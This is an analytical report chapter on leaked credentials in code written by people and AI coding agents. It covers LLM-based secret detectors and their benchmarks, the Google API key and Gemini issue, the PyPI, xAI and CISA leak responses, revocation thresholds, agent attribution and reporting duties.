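Many newer detectors, like IssueGuard, use a language model to filter the strings that regular expressions pick out. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this. On 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings from SecretBench, the trained model raised four false alarms and missed 37 secrets, for a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 97.5%. Without this training or any examples in its instructions, the same model did little better than guessing.

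Some of the apparent mistakes were disagreements about what counts as a secret. The model classified certain test keys from the payments company Stripe as harmless, while SecretBench labels them sensitive, although Stripe's documentation allows them in code that runs in a customer's browser.

The scores are probably too high, however, because the training and test data may overlap, which GitHub took care to prevent with its password model. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, found that 69.3% of SecretBench's samples had surrounding code identical to that of another sample. The researchers trained several detectors on part of the collection and measured how much the copies helped:

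| Detector | Precision / recall with copies | Precision / recall on unique samples |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code | 97% / 98% | 91% / 92% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 92% / 94% | 82% / 79% |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 96% / 86% | 85% / 56% |

The Llama test used random samples from SecretBench, so copies probably raised Llama's scores too. Without them, the scores might drop modestly, since GraphCodeBERT lost only six points on each measure.

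Wang and colleagues' own detector, Argus, examines the string, then the surrounding text, and finally how the rest of the project uses it. It had 96.4% precision and 94.6% recall, at a cost of about two cents per case. But the test included only 97 cases, 57 of which were real leaks. The scores imply two false alarms among about 40 harmless strings, or 5%. If Argus made errors at the same rates on the TruffleHog findings, where only 3.4% were real, its precision would be about 40%. It might do better in practice, because the team chose the test cases by hand and may have picked unusually difficult ones.

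Biringa and Kul report a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 97.5% for a detector based on GPT-2, an early language model. These figures don't measure false alarms, because the detector sorted credentials into eight types and never had to distinguish a credential from harmless text.

A general-purpose model can even flag good practice as a flaw. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models as security reviewers and found that they very often mistook the dotenv pattern for a hard-coded secret. Developers use dotenv to keep secrets out of their code by loading them from a separate file.

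We can also learn little from the test data about code written by agents. The secrets in SecretBench date from before late November 2022, and the Argus cases come from a June 2022 copy of GitHub, so both predate the wide use of coding agents. Chen and colleagues point out that agents' skills leak credentials in ways that existing detectors don't cover. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions.

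A deployer can get more relevant figures by having someone review 200 random alerts from its own agent's work, which is enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. To estimate recall, it would also need to plant credentials and count how many trigger alerts, because a sample of alerts contains no misses.

### The Google API key problem

For over a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. Its instructions had them paste the key into a web page, where it identified the project to bill. Google later allowed keys of the same kind, with the same "AIza" prefix, to give access to Gemini, its AI model. A stranger with one of those keys could read files the owner had uploaded and run up large bills.

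Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* explains how a harmless key could become dangerous without being changed. A developer publishes a Maps key as instructed. Years later, a colleague turns on Gemini for the same project, and the old key also starts to work for Gemini unless someone has restricted it. Google sent no warning when this happened. A search of a November 2025 archive of public web pages found 2,863 keys with this problem. Google had published one of its own keys on a product website by February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

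A scanner can't tell from the string alone which services a Google API key gives access to. GitHub could block every key in that format, but that would interrupt developers who were following Google's instructions. GitGuardian counted more than a million valid occurrences of Google API secrets in 2023, so there would be many interruptions. Truffle Security describes GitHub's decision not to block these keys as deliberate, but it also lets billable Gemini keys through.

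An ordinary validity check doesn't distinguish the two kinds of key, because both work. A more specific check is to request Gemini's list of models, which succeeds only if the key has access to Gemini. The result may be out of date as soon as somebody changes the project's settings.

Revoking every exposed key would break the maps on many websites. When Truffle Security reported in November 2025 that exposed keys could access Gemini, Google first replied that its system was working as intended. It changed its mind after seeing examples from its own websites, and in December it began blocking exposed keys from Gemini while still letting them display maps.

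Google's longer-term solution is to separate the two uses. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that Google is introducing a new type of credential, the auth key, and planned to have Gemini reject all standard keys by September 2026. If auth keys have their own recognisable format, hosts could block them without affecting maps.

### A false alarm about a stolen token

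PHP Boy Scout's *The addresses had no dates* (2026) is an engineer's account of a false alarm that began with an AI agent. The engineer had asked the agent to look into GitLab's new usage limits, and the agent also reported that four unknown machines in Amazon's London data centres had used a token that can publish software releases. A thief with that token could have published altered versions of the engineer's tools.

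The engineer normally ran machines in London but had switched them off in early September. GitLab showed that the token was last used that same afternoon. Over the next hour, the engineer replaced four tokens, deleted another and recreated stored credentials. Searches of five Amazon accounts and a check of 115 recent release tags found no sign of tampering.

The agent corrected itself about two hours after the alarm. GitLab lists up to five IP addresses from which a token has been used, but not when each was used. That afternoon's activity had come from the engineer's home server. The London addresses belonged to the engineer's machines and dated from before the shutdown.

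Replacing the tokens was a reasonable response to the evidence, and it was fairly easy because the engineer controlled everything that used them. The false alarm also exposed a weakness, since every tool and agent had been working under one account. By early evening the engineer had set up seven service accounts with one job each, so a future revocation should interrupt less work. A third party reporting suspicious use of a token should include the time of each use, which would have prevented this alarm.

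False reports can also be deliberate. GitHub revokes tokens on anonymous request because anyone who has a token could already do more harm by using it than by getting it revoked. That reasoning doesn't apply to a Maps key, which anyone can copy from a web page. Issuers that accept anonymous reports should exclude keys that are meant to be public.

### When to revoke automatically

A simple rule is to revoke a credential automatically if

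p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the exposure is real, H is the expected harm that revocation would prevent (excluding damage already done), and C is the cost of the outage if the alarm is wrong. The rule is equivalent to revoking when p is greater than C / (C + H).

Suppose that revoking a credential would prevent an expected $20,000 of harm, but replacing it would take a live service offline for an hour, at a cost of $30,000. The rule then favours revocation only if the exposure is more than 60% likely to be real. If GitHub finds a working key in a public file and the exposure is 95% likely to be real, the expected benefit is $19,000 and the expected cost of a mistake is $1,500, so the key should be revoked. For a suspected database password that nobody can check, flagged by the scanner with 58% precision, the expected benefit is $11,600 and the expected cost is $12,600,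 so a person should look before anyone changes the password.

A monitor can act on weaker evidence when its action can be undone. The owner of an AWS key can deactivate it and reactivate it later, but can't restore a deleted key. DevToCash's *Build a Secret Leak Triage Agent* (2026) applies this distinction to an agent that handles scanner alerts. The agent can look up a key's owner and where the key was last used, and can deactivate the key, but can't delete or create keys. Any AWS permission to deactivate a key also allows reactivating it, so an attacker who took over the agent could turn a leaked key back on.

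If undoing a mistake takes ten minutes instead of an hour, C falls to $5,000 and the threshold to 20%. Temporarily locking the database account would then be justified in the password example.

The rule counts the outage as a cost only when the alarm is wrong, on the assumption that a leaked key has to be replaced anyway. But an owner can sometimes avoid the outage by installing a new key before cancelling the old one. Immediate revocation would then cost $30,000 even when the leak is real, more than the $20,000 it prevents. Deactivation has the same problem, because the owner wouldn't want to turn a leaked key back on.

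In that situation, it may be better to restrict the key or to contact someone who can replace it within ten minutes. In the earlier model, a ten-minute wait leaves an 89% chance of acting before a thief does if the median time to misuse is one hour, and a 25% chance if it is five minutes. For the key that is 95% likely to be exposed, the wait would cost about $2,000 in the first case and $14,000 in the second, both less than the cost of the outage.

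Giving the agent its own key, as suggested earlier, avoids most of this dilemma. If revoking that key would interrupt only $100 worth of work, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, and automatic revocation makes sense for almost any credible alarm.

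## Deciding who watches and who must act

A rule about when to revoke a key helps only if the person who hears about the leak can apply it. Outsiders often find leaks but can rarely stop them, so the outcome depends largely on whom they tell and what that person must do next.

### Three leaks that outsiders reported

PyPI, the Python package registry, dealt with one such report in 17 minutes. *Incident Report* describes how Durbin added a personal GitHub token to local code to get around a limit on requests. The token gave administrator access to the GitHub projects behind PyPI and Python itself. The packaging script set the edited source file aside but kept a compiled copy containing the token, and the package went to Docker Hub, a public registry. The security firm JFrog emailed Durbin and PyPI's security address at 7:09 a.m. on 28 June 2024, and Durbin revoked the token at 7:26.

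Durbin owned the token, understood the report and could act without anyone's permission. But the first package containing the token had been published on 3 March 2023, almost 16 months before the report. Durbin found no sign of misuse, though GitHub kept the account's security log for only 90 days.

With the xAI key described earlier, by contrast, detection was quick but the response was slow. GitGuardian's first alert was automatic and went only to the employee who had committed the key. A person would have recognized from the employee's x.ai email address whose key it was, but nobody at GitGuardian looked because the system had sent hundreds of other alerts at the same time. Two months later, an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, posted about the key on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian.

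GitGuardian then spent several hours looking for someone to notify. xAI's website had no security.txt, a standard file that lists where to send security reports, and the one on X's website had expired in January 2024. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or custom-trained models. Because xAI had issued the key, it could cancel the key without another company's help, and it did so within about a day of the direct report.

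In the leak at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, both the warning and the revocation of the credentials were slow. A contractor had copied internal code and credentials to a personal GitHub account, where they stayed public for six months. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that CISA ignored nine automated alerts from GitGuardian. The agency may never have seen them, because GitGuardian's system normally sends alerts to whoever made the commit.

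On 14 May 2026, Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, took up the case personally. Valadon emailed the contractor and filed a report through CISA's vulnerability disclosure platform, which sent only an automated reply. Valadon then tried CERT/CC (a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports), personal contacts and the journalist Brian Krebs. Once Valadon reached a CISA employee, the repository came down within an hour, according to The Stack.

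CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the leaked AWS keys. The GitHub App key still worked on 20 May, five days after CISA learned of the leak. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* reports that the key had stopped working by 21 May, when some other tokens were still active. In its review, CISA says it had no written procedure for leaks involving GitHub or cloud services and had to create one during the response.

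CISA also reports that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own systems. That can't be literally true, because Truffle Security had tested the app key by authenticating to GitHub with it. CISA may have meant malicious use.

| | PyPI, 2024 | xAI, 2025 | CISA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got the first warning | The token's owner and PyPI's security address | The employee who committed the key | Probably the contractor |
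| From first warning to revocation | 17 minutes | About two months | Unknown |
| From reaching the organisation to revocation | 17 minutes | About a day | Over two days for the AWS keys, at least five for the app key |
| From publication to revocation | Almost 16 months | About two months | Up to about six months |

PyPI responded fastest, but its token was exposed about eight times as long as xAI's key because nobody reported it sooner. Response times differed partly because Durbin had only one token to destroy, while CISA had to replace many credentials from several suppliers.

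At xAI and probably at CISA, the first warning went to the person who had made the mistake. None of the reports mentions an AI agent, but this practice would work even worse with agents. If an agent commits code under its own account, warnings emailed to that account may go unread.

### Comparing seven candidates

Seven kinds of organisation could help monitor agents or respond to their errors. The table compares whether each can see an error, whether it can stop the harm, and what its involvement would cost.

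| Candidate | Sees the trace? | Can stop the harm? | Gains from acting? | Who pays for its mistakes? | What must it read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes, on its own platform | Can block or remove material, but can't cancel most keys | A safer platform, and sales of security plans | Developers whose uploads it blocks | Whatever users upload |
| Issuer | Usually only when told | Yes, for its own keys | Less fraud, but annoyed customers | Customers whose services stop | Its own keys and records of their use |
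| Security firm | Yes, if public | Rarely | Publicity and sales | Owners who act on false reports | Other people's leaked secrets |
| University or non-profit | Yes, if public, while the project lasts | Rarely | Publications | Owners who act on false reports | Other people's leaked secrets |
| Agent developer | Yes, inside the agent's session | Can stop or change the agent | A better product, but bad publicity | Users whose agents stop working | Prompts, files and output |
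| Deployer | Yes, in its own systems | Usually | Protects its own data and keys | Itself and its customers | Its own material |
| Public body | Rarely | Can order others to act | No commercial gain | Taxpayers and the companies it regulates | Incident reports |

Hosts are well placed to watch because they already hold the material and can check it before publication. But GitHub also sells the more complete protection, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the free version limited.

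A key's issuer needs to read very little and can disable every copy of the key at once. Its incentives are mixed, because it may lose a customer if it revokes a key by mistake, whereas the data stolen with a key it leaves working usually belongs to someone else.

Security firms found all three of the leaks above, and they search across many hosts. But they have no power over most of what they find, and searching gives them a lot of other people's private material. Truffle rebuilt the CISA repository from public archives after the agency had taken it down. A thief could have done the same, but few victims would want a company that sells scanners to hold a copy of their passwords. Firms also have more reason to follow up on a leak at a famous organisation, while a small business would probably get only the automated email.

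University researchers have no scanner to sell, and they can get results. Demir and colleagues did so with exposed website credentials, and Chen and colleagues did so with malicious skills. But a backstop has to keep running, and a research project ends when the paper is finished.

The agent's developer can fix the cause of an error for every user. Anthropic, for example, could release an update that stops Claude Code from saving passwords with command approvals. But a developer that monitors its own agent is not an independent check, and it would have to read more private material than any other candidate. Many customers pay for settings that stop the developer from keeping that material.

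Deployers know which material is private and who would be hurt if it leaked, and they usually control the keys. But an error that reaches a backstop has already got past the deployer, and it may be in an employee's personal account that the company doesn't watch.

Public bodies can compel a company to act and have nothing to sell, but they usually depend on other people's reports, which can be wrong. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, was written by software from news coverage. It treats GitGuardian's comparison of leak rates as proof that AI coding tools caused the difference, despite GitGuardian's own warning. The OECD notes that such entries don't represent its official views, but a regulator that relied on this one would start from a mistaken account of the cause.

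### What issuers agree to do

Under the contract in effect since 17 March (GitHub, 2026), an issuer that joins GitHub's partner programme must have its server confirm each report within 15 seconds. If the server fails to do so on five or more days in a month and the issuer doesn't fix the problem within 15 days, GitHub may stop sending reports.

However, the contract sets no deadline for dealing with the key and doesn't require the issuer to revoke it. Truffle Security considers this one reason old keys from participating issuers still work.

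GitHub doesn't guarantee that its detection is accurate, complete or prompt. It can end the programme without notice, and it caps most of its liability to an issuer at $100. The people whose data a thief might take aren't parties to the contract. A deployer should treat the programme as a useful free service that could change, and plan for the possibility that nobody cancels a key.

Issuers can choose whether to tell GitHub how they handled a report and how long it took. They are not allowed to pass reports to third parties. If one company's agent kept leaking an issuer's keys, this rule would presumably stop the issuer from forwarding the reports to the agent's developer.

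A sensible duty would set a deadline for effective action, which could mean revoking the key, restricting it, or getting an answer from the owner. Requiring revocation in every case would go too far, as the Google Maps keys show.

Chrome's rule on certificate logging shows how a dominant company can impose a duty without a law, because few customers would buy certificates that fail in Chrome. The check for a timestamp is automatic, and its result isn't open to dispute. GitHub is dominant among code hosts, but it can't put comparable pressure on the companies that issue keys. Their keys work whatever GitHub does, and expelling a slow issuer from the programme would leave its customers less protected.

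GitHub could instead publish how quickly each issuer responds. If its agreements with issuers allow, it could use its validity checks to retest many of the reported keys after a day. This would help deployers choose between issuers, though nobody has tested how issuers would react.

### Finding out whose agent it was

The issuer of a leaked key can look up the key's owner, so it doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent leaked it. A leaked screenshot is harder to deal with. The finder has to work out which company it came from, because that company knows what is confidential and which customers to warn. If the same mistake appears in hundreds of projects, somebody also needs to tell the agent's developer, who may not know about it.

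An agent usually publishes changes through a developer's account, so *AgenTag* (2026) considers the account an unreliable sign of whether a person or an agent wrote a change, and of which agent it was.

GitHub can sometimes identify the employer when an outsider can't. GitHub's *Public monitoring for secret scanning* explains that the service links a leak to a company if the person responsible is a member of its GitHub organisation or uses an email address on its verified domain. The second method works even if the address is hidden from the public, according to GitHub's launch notice (2026). Such an alert could have reached xAI's security team on the first day. But the service is a preview for paying companies. It also shows an employer what its staff do in their personal projects and names the person who made the commit.

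#### Labels on commits

Some agents label their commits with a co-author line, as Claude Code does. Others appear as the main author or add a line such as "Generated by", and some leave no sign, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Some open-source projects now ask contributors to disclose AI help. One requires every contributor to choose one of three levels, from fully AI-generated to mostly written by a person. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes these rules but says it is unclear how often contributors follow them.

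A label is ordinary text, so anyone can delete it or type a false one. *Agent or Human?* (2026) cites a check of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human work in a widely used dataset. The check found explicit signs of an agent in 5% of them. The true share could be higher, since the check would miss agents that left no such signs.

Software can also guess the agent from its style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 41 features of pull requests, such as the format of commit messages and the length of descriptions. It identified which of five agents had submitted a change with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2%. The method is less useful to someone who finds a leak than this score suggests, because the classifier only had to choose between five agents. *AgenTag* points out that earlier work had not established whether such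 methods can tell agents from people, or whether they depend on templates and labels that a developer could remove. Such a guess might help a finder decide which developer to contact first, but it would be weak grounds for blaming one.

#### Identifiers for agents

A more ambitious proposal is to give each agent a unique identifier that it attaches to its actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that this identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing access tokens can help one service identify who is responsible, but can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

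The deployer could make an identifier hard to forge by signing it with a secret key, as GitHub does with its reports to issuers. The agent would then need access to another secret, and an agent that leaks passwords could leak this one too. Keeping the signing key in a separate service would reduce that risk.

Permanent identifiers would also harm privacy. If a company's agents carried the same public identifier everywhere, a competitor could see which suppliers the company used and what it was working on. A random identifier that changed with every task would reveal much less. The agent's developer could keep a list matching identifiers to customers and use it to forward error reports, so that whoever found the error never learned the customer's name. This would give the developer still more information about its customers, and some deployers might refuse to take part.

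Adoption is another obstacle, since an identifier is useful only if most agents carry one. Services could require identifiers before dealing with an agent, much as Chrome requires timestamps. This requirement is harder to enforce where people and agents use the same service, because an agent without an identifier can pass as a person. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such systems would work at scale.

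#### Searching the model company's records

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method that doesn't require agents to identify themselves. It relies on the fact that most capable agents send what they read to a company that hosts the model:

1. Someone affected by an agent reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive piece of text, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it.
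3. It notes roughly when the agent read the text.
4. It sends the text and the time to the model company.
5. The company searches its records for that short period and finds the customer's account.

The company can then warn the customer or suspend the agent. In tests with real agents, these simple markers identified the right session almost every time when nobody tried to remove them. For operators who try to remove them, the researchers instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a page's topic and layout, because removing those would make the agent less useful.

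The method suits an agent that is still active. An agent that published a screenshot last month and moved on won't return to read a planted reference number. The model company could perhaps search its records for the text of the commit instead, but only if it had kept them and knew a rough date. Zero-retention settings, which protect customers in other ways, would leave nothing to search. The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

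Searching customers' sessions, even for a good reason, is also intrusive. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limiting their number, and recording each one for later audit. Such a system could have shortened the delay after the Hugging Face intrusion, when the victim knew what the agents had done but not whose they were.

### Reporting duties in law and in the Paris Call

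The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties to report serious incidents, but these would not cover most leaked keys. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A leaked development key that nobody misused would not meet this definition, though a leak of patients' records might.

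The Act also limits who must report. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, normally have 15 days to tell a national authority about a serious incident. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a company that might be covered should check the current dates. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

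Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is more likely to apply to an agent's mistake. An organisation responsible for personal data must normally tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A deployer whose agent posted screenshots of customer records would have to consider both duties. These deadlines help regulators and victims, but they are too long to stop a thief who can act within minutes. Neither law expressly requires a host to search for leaks or an issuer to cancel a key that someone else found.

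Governments and AI companies made a looser promise on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call, published in full as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline and names no organisation to receive the alerts.

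The promise covers alerts between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. That passage doesn't mention independent researchers or security firms, who found most of the leaks described so far. Another passage commits governments to offering confidential channels for people who raise concerns about systemic risks, but a leaked password falls far short of a systemic risk.

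The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, and reports that Google and Meta didn't sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. That criticism seems fair for the kind of error a backstop has to catch, and a deployer can't yet count on receiving a warning through the Paris Call.

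### A division of duties

The evidence supports giving each task to whoever can do it quickly without reading much new private material.

Hosts should block the credentials they recognise and report the rest, as GitHub largely does. They should also tell an employer for free when a leak is clearly linked to its verified domain. GitHub currently charges for this, so the companies least able to watch for leaks themselves are the least likely to be told about them.

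Issuers should have a deadline for an effective response and publish how often they meet it. In the earlier example, automatic revocation averted far more harm than an email to the owner. Issuers should also accept reports from strangers, as GitHub does for some of its tokens and as the draft Open Revocable Key Standard would have all issuers do.

Security firms and researchers should keep searching for leaked keys where hosts don't, but an automated email to the committer is not enough. GitGuardian sends too many alerts for people to follow up by hand, but software could test each key again after a week and, if it still worked, write to the organisation's security address. This could have helped in the xAI case only if xAI had published such an address.

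Agent developers should label their agents' commits by default and provide an address where people can report an agent's behavior. When the same mistake turns up in many projects, they should fix the agent instead of relying on each customer to notice it.

The deployer has to decide what is confidential, give the agent separate keys, and notify the people whose data leaked, because nobody else can do these things. It also needs a published contact who can revoke those keys. CISA's review recommends putting reporting instructions in several prominent places and keeping reports about an organisation's own leaks separate from reports about its products.

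Public bodies could set minimum response times and act as a last resort for finders who get no answer. But CISA's own leak showed that even a cybersecurity agency can lack a clear way to receive reports about itself.

### The case for leaving it all to deployers

A rival view is that the deployer alone should be responsible for catching and correcting the agent's errors. The deployer chose the agent, gave it access and benefits from its work. It can prevent errors that no outsider would see, and if it knows that nobody else will step in, it has more reason to check the agent's work. Making one party responsible also keeps the host, the issuer and the agent's developer from each assuming that another will act. Strangers would have less reason to search through other people's files, and no issuer would shut down a live service because of someone else's mistaken report.

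Much of this is persuasive about who should pay, but less so about who should act, because a deployer can't respond to a leak it doesn't know about, as the PixelLeak case showed. Even after a warning, deployers often leave leaked keys working for years.

The whole-burden view also overlooks that the main victims may be people other than the deployer. Patients whose records leak from a small clinic's app had no say in how the clinic set up its agent, and the clinic may not be able to compensate them. If the issuer can cancel the key within a minute with almost no effort, leaving it active to teach the clinic a lesson would mostly hurt the patients.

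The two positions can be combined. The deployer would pay for harm its agent causes and for reasonable costs of the response, which would preserve its reason to be careful, and an issuer would still have to act on a credible report. Issuers would need legal protection for revoking a key in good faith. Without it, they would be inclined to go back to sending an email and waiting, for fear that a customer would claim for lost business.
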